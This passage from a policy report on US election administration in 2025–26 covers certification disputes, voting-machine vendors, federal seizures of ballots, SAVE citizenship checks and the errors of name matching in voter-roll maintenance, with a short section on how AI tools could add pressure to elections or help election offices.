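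Arizona's law is less settled than the Cochise ruling suggests. Another court struck down the section of the state's election manual that gave supervisors no discretion over certification, because it found that the section went further than the statute. Votebeat (2025), a news site that covers election administration, reported that the decision might encourage supervisors to test the law again.

Georgia courts have ruled that county election board members must certify results. Julie Adams, a Republican on Fulton County's election board, abstained from certifying a 2024 primary and sued. The trial judge ruled that board members may not refuse or abstain "under any circumstance", and an appeals court upheld the ruling, according to Newsday. The appeals judges wrote that concerns about errors "are not a basis" for refusing to certify, as quoted by the Georgia Recorder (2025). Members can report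 their suspicions to prosecutors instead. At least 19 Georgia board members, almost all Republicans, refused to certify elections between 2020 and 2024, but The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) notes that every member certified Trump's win.

After the 2026 midterms, Republican canvass board members in six Colorado counties refused to certify the results. This did not block certification, because Colorado needs only a majority of each county's board, and the state certified its results on 27 November. *Republicans In Colorado refuse to certify midterm results* (Robinson, 2026) reports the reasons they gave. One had told reporters over the summer, "I don't need to give you an answer." David Brown, a Boulder Republican, claimed no evidence of wrongdoing but raised a more serious objection, that the board could see only the risk-limiting audit and could not check signatures, software or who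 had handled the ballots. Brown is right that such an audit tests the count and little else, but compliance and security reviews would address his complaint better than a board with no authority to investigate.

Democrats have delayed certification too. In Clark County, Indiana, the local Democratic chair won a temporary court order on the day results were due, after the election board had voted not to count ballots from a polling place with technical problems. The clerk certified about two weeks late, according to LPM News' *Clark County clerk certifies election results after delay caused by lawsuit over* (2026). In 2028, the same delay would end about a week before governors must certify their electors, which is tight but workable. A similar case would be much more dangerous in a populous county in a decisive state, especially if it began late.

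### A few companies in many counties

Thousands of election offices buy their equipment from a handful of companies, so a problem at one company can affect many counties at once. Dominion, the company Trump accused of switching votes in 2020, served more than a quarter of registered voters in November 2024, according to Votebeat's *What's next for Liberty Vote, the company formerly known as Dominion?* (2026). Only Election Systems and Software served more. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that 27 states used Dominion equipment in 2024. In October 2025 Scott Leiendecker, a former Republican election official, bought Dominion and renamed it Liberty Vote. He also owns KNOWiNK, the leading maker of electronic pollbooks, which poll workers use to check voters in.

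Fortune (2025) reports that the new company announced it would align with Trump's March 2025 order on elections. Voting machine makers sell to places run by both parties and usually avoid political statements, and the announcement upset some Colorado clerks. Leiendecker has since met many of them, says he isn't partisan and has told customers that little will change immediately. Mark Lindeman of Verified Voting, a nonprofit that tracks voting equipment, argues that people should judge the company by its performance in certification, testing and audits. That is the right standard, since distrust of the same equipment has moved from one party to the other. In 2003, the chief executive of Diebold, another voting machine maker, promised to help deliver Ohio's electoral votes to George W. Bush, and many of the worries then came from Democrats. Dominion later acquired many of Diebold's voting assets,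 and by 2020 the accusations came from Republicans.

Federal officials have also reportedly asked local officials in Colorado and Missouri to let them examine Dominion equipment from 2020, without success. In 2025, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies took possession of voting machines from Puerto Rico, according to Votebeat. Leiendecker said in January 2026 that nobody from the Justice Department or Homeland Security had contacted Liberty Vote directly about examining its equipment.

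### The executive order of March 2025

On 25 March 2025 Trump signed an executive order that would have changed how states register voters and count ballots. He told the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) to require documentary proof of citizenship on the federal registration form. He told the attorney general to act against states that count mail ballots arriving after election day, and he told the EAC to withhold funds from those states. The EAC was also to rewrite its voting system guidelines so that machines would no longer count votes from barcodes, which voters cannot read. It was then to withdraw certifications issued under the old standards. He directed federal agencies to compare voter rolls with immigration records. Trump argued that earlier administrations had failed to enforce federal election law and that other countries have better safeguards.

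Democratic state attorneys general, the Democratic National Committee and voting rights groups sued. In April 2025 Judge Kollar-Kotelly temporarily blocked the proof-of-citizenship requirement, and in October she made the block permanent. In June 2025 Judge Denise Casper, in Boston, also blocked the requirement and stopped the administration from enforcing the ballot deadline against the states that had brought her case. In January 2026 Judge John Chun, in Seattle, ruled for Washington and Oregon, which vote almost entirely by mail. The Supreme Court halted Trump's second order, on mail ballots, according to NPR's *Here's how Democrats in Congress are preparing for election fraud claims*.

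The courts stopped the parts of the order that required states to comply. The section on barcodes depended more on companies, and it may have had some effect without any ruling. Votebeat reports that Liberty Vote and almost every other manufacturer are moving away from barcodes, though that may also reflect election officials' own preferences. Replacing barcodes with text that voters can read is sensible, and many of Trump's critics would support it. But nearly 93 per cent of states and territories require testing and certification of voting systems, and some require the EAC's approval. A president who controlled the EAC could therefore threaten the certification of equipment in counties that had refused his instructions.

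### The seizure of Fulton County's ballots

On 28 January 2026, FBI agents with a search warrant took more than 650 boxes of 2020 ballots and other records from the election hub in Fulton County, Georgia, which covers most of Atlanta and votes heavily Democratic. The FBI was examining possible "deficiencies or defects" in the count, according to Scripps News' *Georgia's Fulton County ordered to give copy of 2020 election records seized*. A judge refused to order the government to return the boxes, though the government gave the county a digital copy.

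Some of the defects were real. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Federal authorities interview ex-Fulton elections director Richard Barron* (2026) reports that the county is missing 17,852 digital images of ballots from the recount, and that state investigators found staff had probably scanned more than 3,000 ballots twice. The investigators could not tell whether the second scans had added votes. A 2021 state review called the county's processes "sloppy", according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Judge orders Fulton County to hand over 2020 election files*. Counting 3,000 Biden ballots twice would account for only about a quarter of his margin in Georgia. The county still had all the paper ballots, and a separate hand count had already confirmed the result.

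The affidavit supporting the warrant relied largely on claims that election sceptics had made before. Robb Pitts, who chairs the county commission, called the accusations "recycled rumors". One of the people the affidavit cited, Kevin Moncla, had sent the Justice Department a 263-page report alleging "fictitious ballots", among other things. In July the FBI directed about 260 analysts to run hundreds of records checks. The department had charged nobody by late November, ten months after the raid.

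Georgia's State Election Board, which has a Trump-aligned majority, is also seeking the records. In late November a judge ordered Fulton County to give the board copies. The county appealed, citing ballot secrecy, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Judge orders Fulton County to give 2020 records to State Election Board* (2026). The board's chair, John Fervier, called any further pursuit of the 2020 election a waste of taxpayers' money.

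The seizure came five years after the election, too late to change the result. Taking ballots before a recount would be far more serious, because they are useful only while officials can show that nobody has tampered with them. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth, told the Associated Press in a report carried by Boston 25 News that the threat is Trump taking "actions that can't be undone". Administration officials have denied any plans to seize ballots or machines.

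### Officials, poll workers and security support

Investigations put pressure on the people who run elections even when nobody is charged. In April 2026 the Justice Department demanded personal information about thousands of people who had worked on Fulton County's 2020 election, including volunteers. A federal judge blocked the demand in July, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Judge blocks DOJ from getting 2020 Fulton election worker data* (2026).

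In November two FBI agents and two federal prosecutors questioned Richard Barron, who ran the county's elections in 2020, for more than two hours. One of the prosecutors was Dan Bishop, whom the administration has chosen to prosecute election fraud. As a member of Congress, Bishop voted against accepting Trump's 2020 defeat. Barron agreed to the meeting because he expected a subpoena if he refused. He called it cordial but felt that some questions were meant to trap him. Investigators also approached the current elections director. Prosecutors may have good reasons to question officials about missing records, but clerks elsewhere now know that federal agents could question them years later about an honest mistake.

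Election offices rely on people who could easily decide the job is not worth it. Most poll workers in 2024 were over 61. Recruiting poll workers had become easier since 2020, but 47.9 per cent of jurisdictions still reported significant difficulty finding and keeping them. Threats like those Al Schmidt and his family received in Philadelphia make experienced staff harder to replace, and new staff make more of the small errors that later look suspicious.

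Federal security support has also shrunk. In early 2025 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, stopped funding the centre through which election offices shared warnings about cyberattacks. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission (EAC) still helps. According to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026), its field staff logged more than 500 communications in a year about voting systems and related matters, and it planned to finish work on the security of registration and results-reporting systems in 2026. But the EAC serves more than 6,000 jurisdictions, so this help cannot replace continuous monitoring, which small counties are the least able to buy for themselves.

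### The call to "nationalize" voting

In February 2026 Trump told Dan Bongino, a podcaster and former deputy director of the FBI, that Republicans should "nationalize" voting and take it over in about 15 places. He claimed that some states ran crooked elections. The White House later said he was referring to a bill that would require proof of citizenship and photo identification nationwide.

Congress can set national rules for its own elections, but the president cannot take over a state's polling places by order. Judge James Boasberg, the chief federal trial judge in Washington, wrote that the executive branch had "likely violated the Constitution's Elections Clause", as quoted in The Iola Register's *Supreme Court isn't buying Trump's election conspiracies*. The SAVE America Act stalled in the Republican-led Senate.

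In October 2026 a White House spokeswoman told NPR that Trump was "taking decisive action to protect our elections", including by prosecuting election crimes and strengthening security. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, denied that Trump was trying to take over a state election. Democracy Forward, a legal group that has opposed the administration, responded that the search for fraud risked intimidating voters.

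A federal takeover would also be hard to staff. New York alone used more than 102,000 poll workers in 2024. A president could more easily take over a county's elections through an allied state government. After the Fulton raid, Republican state lawmakers renewed calls for the State Election Board to run the county's elections temporarily. A state takeover would still face legal challenges, but the Elections Clause would be less of an obstacle because it gives states authority that the president lacks.

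### Where AI would add pressure, and where it would help

Cyberattacks are the obvious worry, because AI tools can search software for flaws and a flaw in one vendor's product could affect counties in dozens of states. An attack on ballot scanners could give false totals, but a good audit of the paper ballots would catch it. Attacks on other systems might do more harm. Nearly 40 per cent of jurisdictions check voters in with electronic pollbooks, and a failure in a few large cities could create long queues that make some people leave without voting, which a recount could not fix. Hackers could also alter a county's results website on election night, which would not change the real count but could be used to support claims of fraud.

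An incumbent might gain as much from finding a flaw in voting machines as from exploiting it. When Michigan's bipartisan state board met to certify the 2026 results, Patrick Colbeck, a former Republican state senator, asked it to audit some machines first. When pressed for evidence that anything had affected votes, he said he could not provide any without inspecting the machines, according to CBS News' *Michigan Board of State Canvassers certifiy midterm electon results* (2026). The board certified the results unanimously. An AI-written list of security weaknesses would make his argument sound better, even if nobody had exploited any of them.

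AI would probably make the biggest difference to investigations like the one in Fulton County. The FBI needed hundreds of staff to go through the records there. Software could compare every ballot image, scanner log and sign-in sheet much more cheaply, and it would always find something, because every large election includes some mistakes. If the government published thousands of anomalies without explaining them, county staff might spend months answering. In October 2026 Trump offered $1 million for proof of voter fraud, which gives private citizens a reason to run the same search. A law firm that sent a letter to six Ohio counties could use AI to send a tailored letter to every county in the country.

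Ballot secrecy is at risk too. A Princeton researcher showed in 2026 how AI could exploit a weakness in Georgia's voting system to work out, with high confidence, how some people had voted. The federal government now holds Fulton County's ballots. If it could match even some of them to names, voters might reasonably fear punishment, even if no one intended to punish them.

The same tools can help election offices. In Floyd County, Indiana, officials left a commissioner race off hundreds of early and mail ballots in 2026, and the losing candidate wants a new election. Software that compared each ballot design with the official list of races might have caught the mistake before printing. AI could also take only minutes to flag a precinct with more ballots than voters, while staff could still find the cause, and it could help small offices answer records requests. Election offices would still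 need people from both parties to examine the paper ballots, because a losing side that distrusts voting machines is unlikely to trust an AI system's finding that they worked.

Small offices would probably have to buy these tools from a few large companies, perhaps the ones that already supply their pollbooks and scanners. That would give a president who wanted to influence local elections another reason to pressure the vendors.

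## Federal data matching to check voters' citizenship

States decide who is on their voter rolls, and a president cannot remove anyone. Since 2025, however, the Trump administration has given states a fast way to check whole rolls against federal records for registered voters who are not citizens. States do this through Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), an online system run by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

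### SAVE before and after 2025

Congress called for a system like SAVE in 1986 so that government agencies could check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. States have also used it to check voters since 2005, according to the government's *Emergency motion for an immediate administrative stay and stay pending appeal* (2026). SAVE was poorly suited to checking a whole voter roll because officials had to look people up one at a time, using a number assigned by DHS, such as an alien registration number. Election offices often don't have those numbers, and most people born in the United States never get one.

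In his March 2025 order on elections, Trump told DHS to give states free access to systems for checking voters' citizenship, and told the Social Security Administration to open its databases to election officials. DHS launched a new version of SAVE on 22 May 2025. It searches Social Security records, which cover most Americans, including those born in the country. Officials can look people up by full Social Security number or just the last four digits, and can upload a list to check many voters at once. The new version handled more than a million requests a day, according to the solicitor general, the government's lawyer at the Supreme Court (Sauer, 2026, in *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court*).

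### How a check works

*League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, describes how SAVE checks voters' citizenship. An election official fills in a spreadsheet with each voter's name, date of birth, full or partial Social Security number and the reason for the check. SAVE sends these details to the Social Security Administration, which compares them with its master file. The reply shows whether the number, name and date of birth each match, and whether the person has died. It also gives a citizenship code, which is "A" for a US citizen and "B" for a legal immigrant who is allowed to work. Other codes cover smaller groups, and some records have no code.

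If Social Security records show that the voter is a citizen, the check ends there. If they suggest that the voter may not be one, and either the state or the Social Security Administration has a DHS number for them, SAVE searches 16 more federal systems. An analyst then reviews any case that is still unresolved, using paper records if necessary. Without a DHS number, the automated search stops, so some voters who need the most careful checks don't get them. SAVE instead asks the state for more information, possibly a DHS number, which the state probably doesn't have.

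A flag means that federal records have not confirmed a voter's citizenship. SAVE's possible replies include "Lawful Permanent Resident", which describes someone who is not a citizen, although Sauer argues that SAVE "never definitively asserts" that anyone is a noncitizen. Texas announced that it would refer people "deemed non-citizens" under SAVE to its attorney general if they had voted.

Under DHS's standard agreement, states are to contact a voter for proof of citizenship if the data check returns any result other than "citizen". State law determines what happens to people who don't answer. Texas gives them 30 days and then cancels their registration, while Utah keeps them on the roll but sends them a ballot with only federal races on it.

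### Why the records go out of date

Many immigrants get a Social Security number years before they become citizens. The Social Security Administration records their status at the time, and they don't have to report a change until they ask for a replacement card or claim a benefit. A naturalised citizen's record can therefore still list them as a foreigner, and SAVE may return the wrong citizenship status even when it links the record to the right person.

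People who became citizens as children when their parents naturalised, and those born abroad to American parents, can have similar problems. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), they may also find it harder to correct a mistake because they may not have the original documents.

DHS knew about the weakness, and its internal privacy reviews from July and September 2025 warned that inaccurate Social Security data "could cause incomplete or false results". A public fact sheet also acknowledged that SAVE might not confirm the citizenship of people whom Social Security records did not list as citizens. The agency has since taken the fact sheet down, according to ABC News' *System that DHS is urging states to use to assess voter rolls* (2026).

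In Texas, Anthony Nel, a naturalised citizen, lost his voter registration after SAVE flagged him and he missed the 30-day deadline. It had not been restored when he gave sworn evidence in the lawsuit against the system. Another naturalised citizen learned only later that officials had cancelled hers.

### What the states found

By September 2026, 26 states had run more than 65 million voters through the new SAVE, which flagged 28,635 as potential non-citizens, or about 1 in 2,300. These government figures come from Texas Public Radio's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). The government has not published an error rate, and neither DHS nor the Justice Department supplied one when asked, according to KSL's *Supreme Court restores Trump's mass voter verification system*.

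The results below come from Texas Public Radio, KSL and Human Rights Watch. Some of these states combined SAVE with checks of their own.

| Place | Voters flagged or asked for proof | What officials later found | What happened to the voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 2,724 of about 18 million | About 20 per cent were citizens; the state referred 117 people for investigation of possible illegal voting | Removal after 30 days without proof; the state reinstated the citizens it identified |
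| Travis County, Texas | Part of the Texas total | 25 per cent had already proved their citizenship | Same as the rest of Texas |
| Maricopa County, Arizona | 207 | At least 52 of the first 60 investigated were citizens | No mail ballot; provisional ballot only |
| Utah | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 2,000 replied | More than 4,000 received federal-only ballots |
| North Carolina | Nearly 1,400 | The state was still resolving the cases | All citizens could still vote |
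| Alaska | More than 3,000 | The state restored hundreds of registrations | Others marked inactive; their ballots count only after a check |

None of these numbers is a count of confirmed non-citizens. In Texas, about three-quarters of the people flagged were neither reinstated as citizens nor referred for investigation. Some are probably non-citizens who registered by mistake and never voted. Others may be citizens who moved, ignored the letter or could not find their papers in time. Utah's figures have the same problem on a larger scale, because many older voters there registered when the state did not ask for documents.

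Human Rights Watch says evidence in Missouri has disproved claims of widespread voting by non-citizens. Still, in July 2026 DHS alleged that 250,000 non-citizens were registered in four states, almost nine times as many as SAVE had flagged in 26 states. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, did not explain how the department had checked the figure. Some states with large immigrant populations have not used SAVE, so both numbers could in theory be right, but DHS has not published evidence that they are.

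### Why an accurate system can be wrong about most people it flags

When very few people on a list are non-citizens, even a small error rate among the citizens can produce more false matches than correct ones. In a hypothetical state with 8 million registered voters, suppose 1 in 10,000, or 800 people, are not citizens. A system that catches 95 per cent of them will flag 760. If it also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the citizens, it will add about 8,000 false matches, and only about 9 per cent of its flags will be correct.

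The share of flags that are correct is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of voters who are not citizens, *s* is the share of noncitizens the system flags, and *f* is the share of citizens it wrongly flags. Only *f* varies in the table.

| Citizens wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False matches | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 760 | About 8,000 | 9 per cent |
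| 0.01 per cent | 760 | About 800 | 49 per cent |
| 0.001 per cent | 760 | About 80 | 90 per cent |

The new SAVE seems to have a lower false-match rate than the one in the first row. At that rate, it would have flagged about 18,000 citizens in Texas, but it flagged only 2,724 people there in total, so its false-match rate in the state was at most about 0.015 per cent. Even so, at least a fifth of the people it flagged were citizens.

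Maricopa County's results were much worse, although the first 60 cases may not be typical. Arizona has required proof of citizenship to register for state and local elections since 2004, so its rolls probably contained few non-citizens. With fewer non-citizens on the rolls, a larger share of matches will be false, even if the system works equally well.

An American-born voter is very unlikely to have a record that lists them as a foreigner, but someone who naturalised after getting a Social Security number may well have one. A state with many recently naturalised citizens should therefore expect a higher rate of false matches than Texas's average suggests.

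### The case for checking

Federal law requires states to keep accurate voter rolls, and non-citizens who vote commit a federal crime. Officials sometimes make mistakes when registering people, as when New Jersey registered about 6,600 people who had said they were not citizens. Finding such errors also protects the people registered, because a non-citizen who trusts the registration and votes could face prosecution. New Jersey could have found these errors without a federal database, however, because the people had already told the state they were not citizens.

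States had good reason to be frustrated with the old SAVE. Florida, Indiana, Iowa, Ohio and Texas sued over it, claiming it could not usefully answer most of their requests. Supporters also argue that voters will trust the results more if officials have checked the rolls. A few illegal votes would almost never decide a presidential election, but they might decide a state legislative race as close as those in Ohio in 2026.

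The evidence suggests that non-citizen voting is rare. Human Rights Watch cites a CBS News finding that prosecutors had charged 156 people nationwide with offences related to voter fraud since January 2025, out of about 227 million registered voters. Prosecutors will miss some cases, but they would have to miss nearly all of them for non-citizen votes to matter in a statewide race. Checks can also burden people who cannot easily prove their citizenship. A Brennan Center survey found that more than 9 per cent of those polled did not have proof readily available, which would be about 21.3 million people nationally.

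So the case is strongest when the government checks long before an election and searches all of its own records before asking the voter for anything. It is much weaker for a letter sent a few weeks before people vote.

### The June ruling

The League of Women Voters and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, sued over the new SAVE in September 2025. On 22 June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan, a Biden appointee, ruled it unlawful and set it aside nationwide.

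She found that sharing Social Security numbers and related records violated the Social Security Act. She also found several violations of the Privacy Act of 1974, which Congress passed partly to stop the government from building a central file on every citizen. DHS had to publish a notice and invite comments before making the changes, but it published nothing until more than five months after the launch. In its own reviews, DHS had described the changes as "not in compliance" with the Act. She also ruled that the agencies had acted arbitrarily by using citizenship data that they knew to be unreliable. James Percival, DHS's general counsel, responded that the left was stopping the administration from "solving problems they insist do not exist", according to The Washington Times (2026).

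The ruling created a conflict with another court. DHS had settled the lawsuit by Florida, Indiana, Iowa and Ohio in November 2025 by promising to keep the new features, and in July 2026 a federal judge in Florida ordered it to honour that promise. DHS restored the features for those four states only. On 4 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one against suspending Sooknanan's ruling.

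### The Supreme Court's order of 25 September

The administration then went to the Supreme Court, which let it use the new SAVE again until the appeals court rules and any further appeal to the Supreme Court is resolved. Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson, Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan dissented (*Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters*, 2026).

The majority thought the challengers would probably lose because of a 1996 immigration law. The law requires DHS to answer when a state asks about someone's citizenship or immigration status, and it overrides other laws that restrict agencies from sharing this information with DHS. The majority also thought blocking the system harmed the government by stopping it from helping states before the midterms. The justices acknowledged that federal law limited voter removals so close to an election, but noted that states could still make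 individual inquiries. They added that officials have to contact a voter whose citizenship SAVE cannot confirm, according to Talking Points Memo's *Supreme Court Lets Trump Use Beefed-Up Citizenship Verification System*.

Jackson objected that the Court was interpreting two of the laws at issue for the first time, without full briefing or oral argument, Reichmann reports in *SupCo greenlights national citizenship database ahead of midterms*. She also accused the majority of ignoring voters the system had already harmed. In her view, "burdening or disenfranchising even a few lawful voters" outweighed any harm to a government that probably had no authority to act.

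The government says the state is responsible when a citizen loses their registration, because SAVE only returns the result of the check that the state requested. States do make the final decision, and a careful state can check further before it acts. But DHS designed a system for uploading millions of names, encouraged states to use it for entire rolls and knew that some of the data was out of date. It could foresee that some states would cancel the registrations of citizens who missed a letter.

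### The 90-day period

The National Voter Registration Act of 1993 (NVRA) requires states to finish any programme that systematically removes ineligible voters at least 90 days before a federal primary or general election. For the 2026 midterms the 90-day period began on 5 August, and for the 2028 election it will begin on 9 August. The rule gives voters removed by mistake time to notice and correct the error.

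States can still remove individuals during this period, for example when a voter asks to leave the roll or when officials investigate specific information about one person. The clearest example of a systematic removal is running a whole roll through a database and cancelling the registration of everyone who does not reply. The distinction is harder to apply when a state starts with a bulk search and then reviews each flagged voter separately, since one search might lead to several thousand individual decisions.

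The administration and Republican state officials argue that the ban should not cover non-citizens, since they were never eligible to register. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in *Arcia v. Florida Secretary of State* (2014), a case about Florida's earlier attempt to remove non-citizens using SAVE. But in October 2024 the Supreme Court let Virginia continue removing suspected non-citizens a few days before a presidential election, without explaining why.

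The ban covers removals, so states can still take other steps during the 90-day period that make voting harder. North Carolina sent its letters two days before early voting began on 15 October 2026. The state election board later confirmed that every citizen who received one could still vote, but some may have thought they couldn't. Utah mailed its federal-only ballots the same month. Ohio, which now reviews its rolls at least monthly, removed 75 people in September and 90 in October.

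### The Justice Department's suits for voter lists

States choose whether to upload their rolls to SAVE, but the Justice Department has sued states that refused to give it complete voter files, including personal details they normally keep private. It says it needs the files to check whether states are maintaining their rolls as federal law requires.

A federal judge dismissed the department's suit against California's secretary of state, *United States v. Weber*, in January 2026. Sooknanan later quoted the decision, which describes the Privacy Act as meant to prevent "formal or de facto national data banks". The department has a duty to enforce the law on list maintenance, the routine updating of voter rolls, but that law mostly concerns whether a state makes a reasonable effort. An investigator could test that by examining the state's procedures and a sample of records.

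The lawsuits matter for an incumbent because federal agencies can use SAVE too. If the department won a state's full voter list, the government could run its own search and choose when to announce how many suspected non-citizens it had found. The state would then have to respond to a list it had not made and might be unable to check, as California had to when the department raised about 20,000 names just before the 2026 midterms.

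### The order of 31 March 2026

Trump's second election order went beyond answering states' questions by telling federal agencies to combine SAVE with other records and have a list of each state's adult citizens ready 60 days before an election. It also restricted mail ballots to delivery only to people on a federal list, and told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting election officials who give ballots to ineligible voters.

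A group of states sued, and Judge Indira Talwani in Massachusetts blocked the order. An appeals court refused to lift her injunction in late July, but the Supreme Court lifted it on 24 August. The majority held that the states had sued too early and had not shown an injury that would let them sue, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump voting executive order to move forward pending challenges* (2026). DHS and the Postal Service had not yet issued final rules, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *SCOTUS Order Granting Stay of States' Injunction* (2026). Jackson wrote in dissent that no judge had found the order constitutional and that the government was not defending its legality before the Court, according to JURIST's *US Supreme Court lifts block on Trump mail voting executive order* (2026).

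That victory had little effect on mail voting in the midterms. A separate injunction won by the League of Women Voters of Massachusetts still stopped the Postal Service from applying the mail-ballot rules in 2026, according to Brownstone Law's *Supreme Court stays injunction blocking parts of Trump's mail-in ballot order* (2026). In September the Supreme Court also blocked the mail-ballot plan. Later that month, federal officials indicated that they were still working on the citizenship lists, although the 60-day deadline had passed and another legal challenge was under way.

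Supporters think federal lists are a reasonable precaution. Jason Snead, who runs the Honest Elections Project, a group that favours stricter voting rules, said the government "does not want to be complicit in fraud" by sending mail ballots to non-citizens. *Will Supreme Court Ruling Make It Harder for Noncitizens to Vote?* (Lucas, 2026) quotes him and notes that states do not have to use the lists. But the attorney general was ordered to prioritise cases against officials who gave ballots to ineligible people, so the lists could influence county clerks and other officials who have no legal duty to follow them.

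### Whether anyone uses machine learning

No public record shows an agency using machine learning to decide which voters to flag. Court records describe SAVE as software that compares fields, follows fixed rules about which database to search next and sends some unresolved cases to an analyst, so errors at this scale can occur without AI.

The government has the data for a more ambitious check. Reichmann reports that DHS's immigration service has built a separate "data lake" that combines Social Security numbers, biometric data and tax, employment and medical records. A machine learning system could use records like these to estimate the probability that each voter is not a citizen.

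Better matching software would help with some of SAVE's errors. It could match two records for the same person despite a misspelling, a married name or swapped digits in a date of birth. It could also link a person's Social Security record to their naturalisation file to find the DHS number SAVE needs to continue a search. The immigration service that runs SAVE also handles naturalisation, so in many cases proof of citizenship is probably already in its files. A simpler fix would be for the service to tell the Social Security Administration whenever someone becomes a citizen.

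Matching cannot find a record that does not exist, and people who became citizens through their parents may never have applied for a certificate of citizenship. It also cannot ensure that voters open letters asking them to confirm their citizenship. Training a system on past cases could make things worse, because many of the people states have removed from the rolls simply did not reply to these letters. If developers treated them all as confirmed non-citizens, the system would learn to flag citizens with similar records.

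AI could also make the 90-day period easier to evade. Investigating thousands of flagged voters one by one now takes staff time, so a state in a hurry has to skip steps, and a court can see that it did. Software could write a separate file of evidence and reasons for each voter, and the state could claim that it had made thousands of individual decisions. A judge would have to ask whether an official had examined each case or only approved a list.

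## Mass voter challenges and the errors of name matching

In most states, a private citizen can formally challenge another registered voter's eligibility. Challengers used to act mostly on personal knowledge, such as knowing that a relative had died. Since 2020, activists have used spreadsheets and software to challenge thousands of strangers at a time. They don't need public office or access to federal records, so a president's supporters can do this even in counties whose election officials don't want to take part.

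Few mass challenges concern citizenship, the subject of the SAVE checks. *Analyzing mass voter challenges in 2024*, Protect Democracy's review of about 35,000 challenged records from six states, found 34 that concerned citizenship. Challengers more often claim that a voter has moved away, died, registered twice or given an address where nobody lives.

### How a challenge works

Georgia accounted for nearly half of the more than 185,000 challenges that citizens filed nationwide in 2024, as Groves (2026) reports in *Georgia election board promotes new voter-roll tool ahead of midterms*. Any registered voter in the state can challenge anyone else in the same county. In 2021 the Republican legislature made it explicit that one voter can challenge any number of people.

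In March 2022 Frank Schneider, a former finance executive, emailed the election director of suburban Forsyth County, north of Atlanta. He attached a spreadsheet of 13 people who he said had registered at P.O. boxes, and asked for a hearing. His later batches grew to 507 voters in April and nearly 15,800 in October, and he challenged more than 31,500 voters in all, according to ProPublica's *Close To 100,000 Voter Registrations Were Challenged In Georgia*.

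Under Georgia's election code, a voter can ask the county board to remove someone from the roll. The board has to notify that person and hold a hearing, where the challenger must prove the case. A voter can also dispute someone's right to vote in a particular election, and the board decides whether there is probable cause. If there is, the person goes into "challenged" status and may have to cast a provisional ballot.

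Even a failed challenge can burden a voter. In Fulton County, a cancer patient with a weakened immune system drove nearly two hours round trip to defend his registration at a crowded hearing, ProPublica reported.

Georgia changed the rules again in May 2024. The new law lists facts that can amount to probable cause, such as a registration elsewhere or a non-residential address. It lets boards consider the Postal Service's change-of-address records, but not as the only evidence. It also stops boards from hearing new challenges in the 45 days before an election. The Brennan Center, a law institute that campaigns against mass challenges, argues that the law makes it easier to challenge people on unreliable data (*Mass Voter Challenges and Voter List Maintenance in Georgia*, 2020, since updated).

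Some places require better evidence. Florida requires a sworn, individual challenge for each voter, and at least one Georgia county has a written policy that matching names on two lists is not enough to remove a voter, according to the Brennan Center.

### Crosscheck

States matched names on a large scale before private activists did. In the now-defunct Interstate Crosscheck Program, a group of states pooled their voter rolls to find people registered in more than one of them. In 2012 the program compared more than 45 million records and flagged over a million. Each state received a list of its voters who shared a first name, last name and date of birth with someone registered in another state.

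Crosscheck's guide recommended cancelling the older of two matching registrations if the last four digits of the Social Security numbers also matched and the middle names were consistent. But Indiana told local officials to cancel the older registration when only the name and birth date matched. A federal appeals court ruled against Indiana in 2019.

### Why a name and a birth date aren't enough

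Suppose 300 voters have the same name and were all born within the same 50 years, a span of about 18,250 days. If every birth date is equally likely, any two of them have a 1 in 18,250 chance of sharing a birth date. The 300 voters form 44,850 pairs, so on average about 2.5 pairs will match by chance. For *n* people and *d* dates, the expected number of matching pairs is *n*(*n* − 1)/(2*d*).

The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of people. The last column of the table shows the results for lists that give only the year of birth.

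| Voters with the same name | Pairs | Chance matches on full birth date | Chance matches on birth year alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.3 | 99 |
| 300 | 44,850 | 2.5 | 897 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 27 | 9,990 |

In practice, people with the same name share a date of birth more often than this, because parents' choice of names varies with the year and the season. Many women called June were born in June, and many called Josefina were born on 19 March, the associated name day. *One Person, One Vote* (Goel, Meredith and colleagues, 2020) accounted for these patterns in estimating how many Americans voted twice in 2012. An earlier method, which largely ignored them, gave an estimate about ten times higher from the same records.

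About three million pairs of 2012 vote records shared a first name, last name and birth date. Goel and colleagues calculated how many of these matches would occur by chance and treated the rest as possible double votes. They estimated that there were about 33,000 possible double votes, or one for every 4,000 voters, and concluded that about 97 per cent of the matching pairs came from two different people.

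Even one in 4,000 is probably too high, because poll workers sometimes credit a vote to the wrong person. Records showed Charles Jeter, a North Carolina legislator, voting in two states in 2004 because his mother had signed the South Carolina poll book next to his old registration. The researchers calculated that a clerical error rate of 1.3 per cent would explain nearly all the apparent double votes. When they checked paper poll books against electronic records in 47 Philadelphia precincts, they found an error rate of about 1 per cent. If the whole country were like Philadelphia, there would have been about 10,000 double votes, or one in 13,000.

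### Votes lost for each double vote prevented

Goel and colleagues tested Crosscheck's advice using the lists it had sent to Iowa. The 2012 list contained 100,140 pairs of registrations. In 65 per cent of the pairs, at least one record lacked the last four digits of the Social Security number, so an official often couldn't have told whether both belonged to the same person.

Both numbers were available for 34,900 pairs. They matched in about three-quarters of these (25,987), which almost certainly meant that one person had registered in two states. Crosscheck was therefore fairly good at finding duplicate registrations, but voters had used both registrations in only seven of the matching pairs. In 2,542 others, the person had voted once, using the older registration that Crosscheck recommended cancelling.

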